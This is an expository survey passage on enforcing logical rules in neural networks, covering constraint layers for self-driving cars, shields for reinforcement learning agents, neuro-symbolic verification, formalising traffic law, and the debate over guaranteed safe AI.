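### A pedestrian the network misses

Suppose a person in dark clothes steps into the road at night, away from any traffic light. The concept extractor assigns a probability of 0.02 to a pedestrian and 0.01 to a red light. The layer treats the two as independent and computes the probability that both are absent as 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97, so it outputs "go" with probability 0.97. The car hits the person even though the prediction is valid.

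The layer worked as designed. The two probabilities are all it receives about the image, and an empty road could produce the same two numbers. A cautious designer might make the car stop whenever the probability of "stop" exceeds 1%. Here it is 3%, so the car would stop, but it would also stop on every empty road that produces those numbers. It would still drive on if the extractor had given the pedestrian a probability of 0.0001. How much such caution helps depends on the accuracy of the extractor's probabilities, which the rule cannot improve while the car is driving.

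### How often unconstrained networks break known rules

Enforcing rules would be unnecessary if networks learned to follow them from examples alone. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) tested whether they do. The team used 22 videos of street scenes, each about eight minutes long, in which annotators had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights. Each box has some of 41 labels, such as "cyclist", "turn left" or "bus stop". The team wrote constraints on these labels by hand and kept the 243 that held for every annotated box. Most of them forbid two labels from appearing together, such as red and green on a traffic light. Together, the constraints allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

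Six video-recognition models trained without the constraints broke at least one of them in more than 90% of their predictions, at every confidence threshold tested for accepting a label, from 0.1 to 0.9. All six sometimes labelled a traffic light both red and green. Higher accuracy did not always mean better compliance, since one of the more accurate models broke the constraints more often than a less accurate one.

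Many of the violations behind the 90% figure, however, were probably omissions, in which too few labels reached the threshold, rather than contradictions like the red-and-green light. Two of the constraints require every box to have an agent and every agent other than a traffic light to have a location. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly these two, and the models broke about two constraints per prediction. Violations were also most frequent (99%) at the highest threshold, where the models output the fewest labels.

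Violation rates vary widely between tasks. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* used randomly generated logical constraints and found that plain networks broke them in about 10% of outputs with two clauses per variable and 4% with four. The rate fell because the tighter constraints left so few possible outputs in the data that the prediction task became easier.

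### What enforcement changes

In ROAD-R and the experiments below, the constraints apply directly to outputs that all had training labels, so both test compliance separately from the grounding problem that arises when concepts have no labels.

Giunchiglia and colleagues first trained their six models with a penalty for breaking the constraints, using three versions of fuzzy logic. The penalty raised accuracy more often than it lowered it, but it never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke the constraints. The team then corrected the outputs with a solver, without changing the networks. This removed every violation and took on the order of a millisecond. Flipping as few labels as possible lowered accuracy for all six models, but accuracy never fell when the solver gave more priority to keeping the labels that the model usually predicted more accurately.

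The best results came from combining a penalty with correction. For the top model, the share of predictions that violated any of the 243 constraints fell from at least 92% to zero, but accuracy at finding and labeling road users in video frames rose only from 30.78 to 31.81 on a 100-point scale. Even that slightly overstates the gain, because the team reported the best of several settings for each method.

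Enforcement affects accuracy more when the output has many interlocking parts, such as a path across a map, which is useless if one step is missing. Ahmed and colleagues compared their semantic probabilistic layer with plain networks and penalties on three such tasks. One was to find the shortest path through a 4×4 grid with some edges removed. Another was to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi, given their ranking of six others. The hardest was to find the minimum-weight path across a 12×12 Warcraft terrain map.

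*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) extended the Warcraft task to 30×30 maps, on which earlier exact methods exceeded a limit of five seconds per training example. The CASPER layer fixes the output variables one at a time in a chosen order. At each step it finds the values the rules still permit, given the values already fixed, and picks the one the network gave the highest probability.

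| Task | Method | Valid outputs | Entirely correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | Plain network | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| | Semantic loss | 75.2% | 28.5% |
| | Semantic loss with entropy term | 91.6% | 30.1% |
| | Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 37.6% |
| Sushi ranking | Plain network | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| | Semantic loss | 69.8% | 15.0% |
| | Semantic loss with entropy term | 96.0% | 18.2% |
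| | Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 20.8% |
| Warcraft, 12×12 | Plain network | 56.9% | 55.0% |
| | Semantic loss | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| | Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 78.2% |
| Warcraft, 30×30 | Plain network | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| | CASPER | 100% | 12.1% |

The layers produced the most correct outputs on all four tasks, so compliance did not come at the expense of accuracy. But large gains in validity can bring small gains in correctness. On the sushi task, adding an entropy term, which favors confident predictions, raised the share of valid rankings by 26 percentage points and the share of correct ones by 3. On the 30×30 maps, CASPER always found a valid path, but 88% of the time it was not the cheapest. (Not every such error is serious. On the 12×12 maps, Ahmed and colleagues found that the layer's incorrect paths usually cost only slightly more than the best one.)

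Ahmed and colleagues also ran their layer on 12 datasets in which labels form a hierarchy, so that predicting "cat" requires predicting "animal". All of its predictions complied with the hierarchy, but the share that were entirely correct ranged from about 2% to 86% across the datasets.

### When correcting an output improves it

The evidence on CCN+, the layer that adjusts each output variable in turn, is mixed. Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues report in *CCN+* that it outperformed plain networks and the best earlier models on 19 datasets, including one on autonomous driving. In Konathala and colleagues' comparison, it raised the share of paths with the lowest total weight on 12×12 maps from 59.7% to 74.2%. But on the synthetic tasks with two to four clauses per variable, its effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.0 points to a loss of 1.6, differences close to the random variation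 between runs. With 16,000 training examples, it reduced accuracy by 1.3 points.

On the same synthetic tasks, a different correction method always raised accuracy, by 1.6 to 3.9 points. It used an exact solver to replace each invalid output with the nearest valid one. On ROAD-R, by contrast, making the fewest possible changes lowered accuracy for every model.

The way each experiment measured accuracy probably explains much of the difference. The synthetic tasks count an output as correct only if every part is right. An invalid output is therefore already wrong, so a correction that leaves valid outputs alone can't lower the score. (CCN+ can lower it because the layer is also present during training and changes what the network learns.) ROAD-R scores each label separately, so a correction can lower the score. Suppose the light is green, and a network wrongly reports a red light but correctly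 outputs "go". Changing "go" to "stop" makes the output valid but leaves two labels wrong instead of one.

Enforcement also removes a useful warning. An invalid output from a plain network shows that something has gone wrong, which makes its valid outputs more trustworthy. On the 12×12 Warcraft maps, 56.9% of the plain network's paths were valid and 55.0% were correct, so about 97% of its valid paths were correct. With the layer, every path was valid and 78% were correct. On the 30×30 maps, 80% of the plain network's valid paths were correct, compared with 12% of CASPER's. Validity is therefore a weaker sign of correctness with the layer than without it. Engineers can preserve the warning by recording each time the layer overrides the network's preferred output.

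### Why a layer's compliance carries over to new inputs

A penalty lowers violations on the training examples. Engineers can test the network on new inputs, but this only estimates the violation rate. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no violations, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so it could still commit about 36 violations an hour. The estimate also doesn't apply in conditions unlike those in the test.

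A layer supports a claim about every possible input:

$$\forall x: \; (\hat{c}(x), \hat{y}(x)) \models K.$$

This holds because the layer can only output combinations that satisfy $K$, whatever numbers it receives from the network. Konathala and colleagues proved such a result for CASPER, covering any input, any network and any order of the variables, as long as the constraints can be satisfied.

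The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the guarantee holds even for an untrained network with random weights. It also holds in fog, in unfamiliar cities and with a dirty lens, but it gives no evidence that the system perceives anything correctly in those conditions.

Konathala and colleagues also tested whether a network learns the rules when trained with the layer in place. It learned very little of them, and the compliance came from the layer. When they removed the layer after training, the share of valid paths on 12×12 maps fell from 100% to 60.5%, slightly below the 62.5% of a network trained without it. Adding the layer only after training gave 100% valid paths and almost the full gain in accuracy (78.3% minimum-cost paths, against 78.7% with the layer present throughout).

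Other networks do learn constraints from data. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* includes a model that predicts outputs one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account. It was never given the constraints, but it broke them in only 1.12%, 0.44% and 0.00% of outputs with two, three and four clauses per variable, respectively. It was also more accurate than either correction method. These results seriously challenge the idea that a system needs explicit rules to comply in practice. But even the 0.00% result doesn't guarantee compliance on other inputs, and the test inputs came from the same source as the training data. The paper suggests adding a solver to the sequential model, which would guarantee compliance.

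A method that guarantees compliance can also be less accurate than one that doesn't. In adding two 100-digit handwritten numbers, CASPER got 13.8% of the sums right, while DeepSoftLog, which does not guarantee compliance, got 28.0%.

The layer's guarantee holds only if the layer stays in place, computes exactly and has correct code. At least one output must also satisfy the rules, and if the rules refer to the input, such an output must exist for every input. Any preparation the layer needs must also finish. CASPER compiles its constraints in advance, and in the worst case the computation required grows exponentially with the number of earlier variables that constrain a later one.

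When these conditions hold, the guarantee can extend to very large problems. CASPER handled sums of 1,024 handwritten digits, and its total always matched the digits it had predicted. But an extractor that reads 99.5% of digits correctly would read all 1,024 correctly only about 0.6% of the time.

### Shields for agents that act

Checking each decision separately is not enough for a system that acts over time. A car can obey every rule until it is too close to a cliff to brake, at which point no available action is safe. A *shield* prevents this by blocking actions that could lead to such a position, as well as those that break a rule immediately. (The package that Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues describe in *PiShield* is a layer like CCN+, not a shield in this sense.)

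In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their method needs a specification and a rough model of how the environment can respond to the agent's actions. The model can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety.

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve, and its task is to learn how to use as little energy as possible. The specification contains the requirements

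$$G(\text{level} > 0) \;\land\; G(\text{level} < 100),$$

where $G$ means "at every moment". It also requires the valve to keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. According to the model, between 0 and 1 liter flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 liters per second. The model omits how energy use depends on the water level, because the agent can learn that safely.

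The method combines the specification and the model into a game between the controller and the environment. At each turn the environment makes any move the model allows, and the controller chooses an action. For the tank, this game has 602 states. An algorithm finds all the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

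The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which the tank may gain up to 6 liters. The level could therefore reach the forbidden 100 liters from 94, but only 99 from 93. When the water runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters, because up to 3 liters may drain while the valve has to stay closed.

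Engineers can place the shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices. A shield placed after the agent also works with an agent that has already finished learning. It must remain after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields enforce the specification and interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation.

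Shields also work during training, which Marra and colleagues consider especially important where trial and error has physical or social consequences. A penalty cannot offer the same protection because the agent has to make a mistake before the penalty can discourage it.

However, the proof's guarantee holds only while the environment fits the model. If a fault lets in 3 liters per second instead of 2, the shield still permits the agent to open the valve at 93 liters, and three seconds later the tank could have to hold 102. In the game, any state where the environment has departed from the model counts as a win for the controller, because the controller only has to work in environments that fit the model.

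The guarantee also depends on the sensors. If the gauge reads 5 liters too low, a tank that holds 97 liters appears to hold 92, and the shield permits an action that could raise the true level to 103. In a car, the concept extractor serves as the gauge. If it misses a pedestrian, a shield that relies on it will let the car drive toward that person.

### Shields for uncertain perception

Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, let the shield take uncertainty into account. Their method takes probabilities for safety-relevant facts from sensors or images and feeds them to a program in ProbLog, the probabilistic logic language that DeepProbLog extends. The program contains rules such as "the situation is safe if no crash occurs", and it computes $P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ is safe in state $s$. If $\pi(a \mid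 s)$ is the probability with which the agent would choose that action, the shielded agent chooses it with probability

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s, a')\, \pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

The formula lowers each action's probability in proportion to its danger, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It is differentiable, so an agent can learn with the shield in place.

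Apply this to the car that sees a red light with probability 0.9 and a pedestrian with probability 0.2. Going is safe with probability 0.08, and stopping is always safe. If the agent would choose "go" 90% of the time, the shielded probability of "go" is

$$\frac{0.08 \times 0.9}{0.08 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.1} \approx 0.42.$$

The shield has more than halved the chance of going, but the car still goes 42% of the time when going is 92% likely to be unsafe. If the agent's initial preference for "go" were 99.9%, the shield would only reduce it to 98.8%, though training may correct such a strong preference. This kind of shield rules out an action only if the action has zero probability of being safe, so it does not provide the hard guarantee that the water-tank shield does.

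The shield helps even less with the missed pedestrian. The extractor's probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 make going appear 97% safe, so the shield lowers the preference for "go" only from 90% to 89.7%. Accounting for uncertainty is useful when the network's probabilities reflect its errors, which they don't in this case.

Looking several steps ahead is also harder for a probabilistic logic program than for the game-based method, which finds dangerous positions automatically from its model. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), the program can look ahead this way only if it represents future transitions itself, and these may be cumbersome to specify exactly. Marra and colleagues add that reasoning over longer horizons can require much more computation. Where full certification is infeasible, they suggest bounding the probability of failure, certifying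 individual components, or limiting the guarantee to stated operating conditions. They consider it an open problem to determine when guarantees for components extend to the whole system.

### Proving that a network complies

Engineers can also try to prove that an existing network already complies, without adding a layer or a shield. In software engineering this is *verification*, which checks a system against its specified requirements. Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, distinguish it from *validation*, which checks whether the system performs as expected and delivers the desired result. A successful proof covers every input in the range examined, so it could give a network trained with a penalty a guarantee that testing cannot.

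Verification tools usually need the requirement written as a formula over the network's numerical inputs and outputs. Engineers can write "changing any pixel by less than 1% must not change the decision" in this form, but nobody knows how to write "there is a pedestrian in this image" as inequalities over pixels.

Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed using a second network to define such a concept. They call it a *specification network*. If $s$ is a network trained to detect pedestrians and $f$ is the network that drives the car, the requirement becomes

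$$\forall x: \; s(x) = \text{pedestrian} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{stop}.$$

Both sides of the requirement now refer to network outputs. Xie and colleagues showed how to reduce such requirements to ordinary network verification, so that existing tools such as Reluplex and Marabou can check them. Such a tool searches for an image that $s$ classifies as containing a pedestrian but for which $f$ outputs "go". If it proves that no such image exists, the requirement holds.

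The proof covers whatever inputs $s$ classifies as containing a pedestrian, which is why Marconato and colleagues warn that wrong grounding undermines this kind of verification. If $s$ fails to detect people in the dark, the requirement does not restrict what the car does around them. Conversely, the tool may report a violation for a meaningless pattern of pixels that $s$ classifies as a pedestrian but that no camera would ever produce.

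Unlike a layer inside the car, which relies on the car's own extractor, a separately trained specification network can reveal a pedestrian that the extractor missed, if it makes different mistakes. But two networks trained on the same daytime footage may well miss the same pedestrians at night.

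## Whether the written rules capture what is wanted

A layer that enforces $K$ enforces whatever an engineer wrote, mistakes included.

Sometimes a rule is wrong. Suppose an engineer types "and" where the driving rule needs "or", so that the car stops only when there is both a pedestrian and a red light. With a probability of 0.9 for the red light and 0.2 for the pedestrian, the layer gives "stop" a probability of 0.18 instead of 0.92. The car runs the red light even though its output satisfies the rule as written.

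A rule set can also be incomplete. If a police officer holds up a hand at a green light and the rules' vocabulary has no concept for police officers, "go" satisfies every rule. Rules can also be too strict. A car that may never cross a solid line will wait indefinitely behind a broken-down van. A correct rule can go out of date if, for example, a city lowers a street's speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h and the car's rules still allow 50.

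Let $A$ be the combinations of circumstances and decisions that people would accept, and $[K]$ the combinations that satisfy $K$. An incomplete $K$ allows some combinations outside $A$, while an overly strict $K$ excludes some that are in $A$. The mistyped "and" does both, because it permits running a red light and forbids stopping for one. When the world changes, $A$ changes but $[K]$ does not.

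Recorded driving can reveal rules that are too strict, because some acceptable decision in the recordings will break them. Giunchiglia and colleagues applied this check by keeping only the constraints that held for every annotated box. But the check cannot find a missing rule, since good driving satisfies the rule set whether or not it is complete. It also needs annotated concepts, because without them a network can learn distorted concepts that make a faulty rule appear to fit.

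### What faulty rules do to a trained network

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, found this distortion in Scallop, a neuro-symbolic system trained on labels. They compared it with a pipeline in which Gemini, a general-purpose Google model, identified the concepts without special training. In the cases that Scallop got right and the Gemini pipeline got wrong, Scallop's concepts were also correct 16% of the time for identifying plants from photographs of leaves, 14% for questions about geometric scenes, and 0% for family relationships in short stories.

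In one story, the rules could not derive the answer from the true facts. Gemini extracted those facts correctly, so its pipeline failed. Scallop wrongly extracted that Benjamin was Timothy's son, from which the rules derived the right answer.

The leaf rules came from a forestry database and identify a species by the leaf's edge, shape and texture. Human judges rejected Scallop's description of the edge in 59% of the disputed cases and of the shape in 60%. On texture, the judges agreed with one another barely more than chance, so the photographs probably don't show it clearly. A rule can therefore be true and still be unsuitable because it depends on something the input doesn't show. These results show that accurate labels can hide a bad match between the rules and the data, but they don't estimate how often trained networks invent concepts in general, because Stein and colleagues selected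 cases where the more literal reading had failed.

One possible remedy is to make the rules soft. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, give each combination of concepts the weight

$$w(c) = p(c \mid x)\, \exp\Big(-\beta \sum_j \lambda_j v_j(c)\Big),$$

where $v_j(c)$ is 0 if the combination satisfies rule $j$ and at most 1 if it does not, $\lambda_j$ is the importance of that rule, and $\beta$ sets the strength of all the rules together. With $\beta\lambda_j = 3$, a combination that fully breaks one soft rule keeps about 5% of its weight instead of losing all of it, so strong evidence from the image can still prevail.

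Hard rules are brittle. Suppose someone adds the false rule that every scene contains a red or a green light. On a country road with no traffic lights, the correct label is "go", which excludes a red light. That leaves only a green light, so training teaches the extractor to report green lights where there are none. If a second false rule also excluded a green light, "go" would have probability zero and the example would provide no usable training signal.

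Song and Hoehndorf proved that one false hard rule can cause this kind of collapse if it excludes a combination that occurs. For soft rules, they proved a limit on the damage. If the errors change the total penalty on any combination by at most $\varepsilon$, they change the logarithm of its prior probability by at most $2\beta\varepsilon$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the probability changes by a factor of at most about 2.7. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the maximum factor rises to about 400, so the limit is weak when a false rule has a large weight.

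The experiments measured label accuracy and, separately, the extractor's F1 score on the concepts. An F1 score of 1 means the extractor found every concept and raised no false alarms.

| Task | Treatment of the added rules | Label accuracy | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, six concepts | Soft | 76.8% | 0.362 |
| | Hard | 76.7% | 0.336 |
| | Switched off | 76.7% | 0.332 |
| Three-bit logic | Soft | 99.99% | 0.780 |
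| | Hard | 99.97% | 0.520 |
| | None | 99.99% | 0.776 |
| Digit addition | All rules, soft | 98.8% | 0.498 |
| | Ordering rule removed | 98.6% | 0.260 |
| | None | 98.6% | 0.222 |

The logic task shows that a rule can be too strict. Its added rule lists three combinations of bits that usually occur, but the data also contain others. When the rule was hard, the concept score fell by a third, probably because all three combinations have a zero in the first position, so the system could never explain a label with a one there. Making the rule soft avoided the harm but brought no clear benefit over leaving it out.

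In digit addition, removing an added rule that discouraged the system from swapping the left and right digits almost halved the concept score. Label accuracy hardly changed on any of the three tasks, so a developer who monitored only the labels would have missed the drop.

Song and Hoehndorf also corrupted the soft rules for digit addition. Deleting rules at random gradually degraded the system's concepts. Adding a false rule that favored a wrong reading of the digits biased the results, more strongly as the rule's weight increased. A system with soft rules thus tolerates missing rules better than heavily weighted false ones, and it no longer guarantees compliance. As a compromise, they kept a rule hard only where the task's construction guarantees that it is true, such as the rule that each image shows exactly one digit.

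Marra and colleagues also note that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints can worsen performance or push solutions away from the data distribution, toward outputs unlike any in the training examples. Suppose the network driving a car behind the broken-down van assigns a probability of 0.90 to crossing the solid line, 0.09 to waiting and 0.01 to driving along the sidewalk. A layer that forbids crossing the line removes the first option and rescales waiting to 0.90 and driving along the sidewalk to 0.10. Because the layer has no rule against driving on the sidewalk, that option becomes ten times as likely.

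### What happened when researchers formalized traffic law

Traffic law looks like a favorable case for written rules because legislators have already written them. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center explain in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) that United Nations regulations require developers to demonstrate that automated cars comply with local traffic rules. Developers also have a practical reason to formalize these rules, since formal proofs and automatic monitoring can provide evidence of compliance only if a machine can interpret them.

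Researchers have translated a fair number of traffic rules into formal logic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys formal versions of German highway rules, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic's provisions on following distance and overtaking, and a machine-readable "Digital Highway Code". *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) covers junctions. Most of the highway work uses *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Some versions also measure how far a car is from breaking a rule, not just whether it has broken one.

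Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, worked through the German rules for roads with separate carriageways. They split each rule into a premise and a conclusion, then moved the legal exceptions into the premise. A simplified version of "keep right" is

$$\Box\big(\neg\,\text{dense traffic} \land \neg\,\text{built-up area} \Rightarrow \text{rightmost lane}\big),$$

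where $\Box$ means "always". The full rule has a further exception for roads with three or more lanes in one direction.

The logical structure caused less trouble than the words inside it:

| Wording in the law | Formal version | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake at a "substantially higher" speed | At least 10 km/h faster | The figure comes from court rulings about trucks |
| Leave the right lane if "traffic density justifies" it | At least a set number of vehicles within a set distance | The law gives neither number |
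| Move back "as soon as possible" | Do not move back before the gap is safe | A car may now stay out indefinitely |
| Do not impede traffic "without good reason" | Do not fall too far below the speed of nearby cars | What counts as a good reason |

The formal version of "as soon as possible" still prohibits moving back too early but no longer requires moving back promptly. Esterle and colleagues knowingly relaxed the rule this way because it has so many exceptions.

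"Safe" was easier to formalize where it meant a safe following distance, because physics supplies most of the definition. If two cars travel at the same speed $v$ and the rear car reacts after a delay $t$, it needs a gap of at least

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v^2}{2b_{\text{front}}},$$

where each $b$ is a car's braking deceleration and the rear car brakes no harder than the front one. At 30 meters per second with a one-second delay, the gap is 30 meters if both cars brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car manages only 5 m/s², it is about 64 meters. Other researchers have used a theorem prover to verify a formal definition of safe distance, but a proof cannot supply the braking figures, which depend on the road surface. "If safe" in a broader sense, covering everything a careful driver would notice, has no comparable formula.

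Esterle and colleagues also found a conflict in the law itself. On a motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let merging cars in one at a time. The law does not list the merging rule as an exception to the right of way. If an engineer enters both as hard rules, the car may have no permitted action, and a compliance layer needs at least one.

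The translation also left out pedestrians, cyclists, breakdowns and poor visibility. These omissions are reasonable for a research project, but the formula contains no warning about them. Esterle and colleagues tested the rules on recorded traffic and found errors in the definitions. Westhofen and colleagues use the term *congruence problem* for the general difficulty of making the meaning a system gives to a rule match its legal meaning. A match may not last, because courts keep interpreting the law.

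### Exact requirements and open-ended aims

Other requirements can be written exactly. A set of road segments is a valid route if the segments connect, the start and the destination each touch one chosen segment, and every junction in between touches two. Conservation laws are similar. The change in the volume of water in a tank must equal the inflow minus the outflow, and a program can check this to within measurement error. Such rules refer to a fixed list of quantities, and checking them requires no judgment.

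Avoiding harm is hard to specify precisely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls "harm" a vague predicate, because people disagree about borderline cases. Whether a piece of advice harms someone also depends on who follows it and what happens next. Engineers can substitute something measurable, such as the number of collisions, but a system that optimizes the substitute may satisfy it in ways nobody wanted, such as a car avoiding collisions by staying parked.

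A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the same distinction within software. Engineers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. To prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server, they would first have to describe every way the rest of the internet can break.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

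Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless propose basing AI safety on formal specifications. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence that a system is safe.

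Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. Handwritten rules for a few tractable properties are at level 3. Level 4 uses logic in which neural networks define some of the concepts, much as in the neuro-symbolic car, so it has the same grounding problem. For driving, they suggest a "rulebook" that ranks the rules by priority, which could settle conflicts like the one over merging. Monitors would check whether the car has left the situations its designers modeled, and if it had, a smaller set of core rules would apply.

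Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. One analysis Dickson cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Despite large investments, self-driving cars still have no formal guarantee against crashing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality.

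The objection is strongest for open environments, where designers cannot list in advance everything that might matter. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Sanjit Seshia and colleagues as saying that engineers may not even be able to identify all the features of the environment that a model needs. Seshia later co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, so its supporters were aware of the difficulty.

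*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers partly by narrowing the approach's scope to domains where the science is well understood, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It considers the approach unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain. In suitable domains, the model does not have to be exact. It can include the bound that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature, and a guarantee based on that bound holds as long as the bound is correct.

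This kind of caution makes specifications stricter. The essay's example is a screening system that rejects any genetic sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter human cells. It would also reject some useful gene therapies. A DNA synthesis company may find that loss acceptable, but a car that stops for everything that might be a pedestrian would be of little use.

Another reply is to use probabilistic bounds. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe in the model stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million guarantees only about a 96.5% chance of staying safe for an hour, which would be far too weak. The value of $\varepsilon$ also needs justification. If it comes from road tests, the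 guarantee depends on the kind of evidence it was meant to improve on.

The verifier can also check something easier than general safety. In one design, it checks only that a simpler backup controller could still return the system to a safe state, and it hands control to the backup while recovery is still possible. The proof then covers a shorter period, but engineers still have to define which states are safe.

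Supporters also hope that AI will help write the specifications, for instance by finding surprising cases that a draft permits. Learning a specification from human behavior is harder to defend because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, most kinds of data fit many different accounts of what people want, even when the data are unlimited. Learned world models have a similar weakness. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety, because errors in perception, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

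*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no finite verifier can certify every policy-compliant case of arbitrarily high complexity. A system can still refuse any action that its verifier fails to certify. It will then refuse some safe actions, but the result does not make the certified ones unsafe.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The largest practical test described in these exchanges is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The program, which Dalrymple led at first, aimed to show that AI could control physical systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the program stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for this purpose because general models were improving so fast that he expected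 them to acquire the needed abilities anyway.

The program then moved toward software. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, though existing work on physical systems continues. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defense rather than to the critics' objections. The program now concentrates on software, where both sides agree that specifications can be exact, and the harder claim about physical environments remains largely untested.

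In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis of May 2026, current program director Nora Ammann keeps physical systems as a later goal but considers timely international agreement on mandatory verification less likely than before. She expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The program therefore funds tools that help people state what they want and find hidden assumptions, and research on how those affected by a system should decide which risks are acceptable.

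## Reasoning shortcuts: right answers from wrongly learned concepts

Marconato and colleagues show that a network can get every label right while relying on wrongly learned concepts, a failure called a reasoning shortcut. This can happen even when the rules are correct, the labels contain no errors and examples are plentiful, contrary to the grounding premise that a network which gets every label right has also learned the concepts. Faulty rules can also distort a network's concepts, as they did for Scallop's leaves and family trees.

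The formal definition starts from the true concepts. Take all the images with the same true concepts $c^*$, such as a pedestrian and no red light, and note which concepts the extractor outputs for them. Repeating this for every combination gives a map $\alpha$ from true concepts to learned ones. Let $\beta_K(c)$ be the label that the rules $K$ derive from the concepts $c$. The map is a reasoning shortcut if

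$$\alpha \neq \text{identity} \quad \text{and} \quad \beta_K(\alpha(c^*)) = \beta_K(c^*) \;\text{ for every } c^* \text{ in the training data.}$$

The identity map, which leaves every combination unchanged, is the intended solution. The equation means that the learned concepts lead to the same labels as the true ones, so no training example reveals the difference. The definition also requires that the network be able to produce $\alpha$. This requirement matters because some network designs exclude nearly all the wrong maps.

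### Digits, traffic rules and bits

Suppose a digit reader trains on only two sums. A pair of images showing 4 and 5 is labelled 9, and a pair showing 3 and 2 is labelled 5. One network reads each image separately. It may learn the digits correctly, but Marconato and colleagues point out that it may also read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. These readings still give the right sums, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 ways of reading the four digits fit the labels, and 59 of them are shortcuts because they misread some of the digits.

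More data solves the problem in this case. The example 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read a 5 as a 5, and therefore a 4 as a 4, which leaves six maps. A further example, 5 + 3 = 8, determines how it reads a 3 and then a 2, so only the correct map remains.

The extra sums work because the network reads each image separately, so it must read a 5 as the same digit wherever it appears. A network that reads both images together can treat the 5 in "5 + 5" as one digit and the 5 in "5 + 3" as another. Nine pairs of digits add up to 10 and nine add up to 8, so the four training sums would then leave 10 × 6 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 maps.

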